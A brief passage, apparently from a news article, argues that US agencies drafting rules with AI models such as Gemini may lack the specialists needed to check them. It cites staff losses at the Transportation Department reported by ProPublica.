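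Governments need specialists to follow such a rule, and those that use models to save money may not have enough of them. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. Those who left may include the people best able to validate a Gemini draft.
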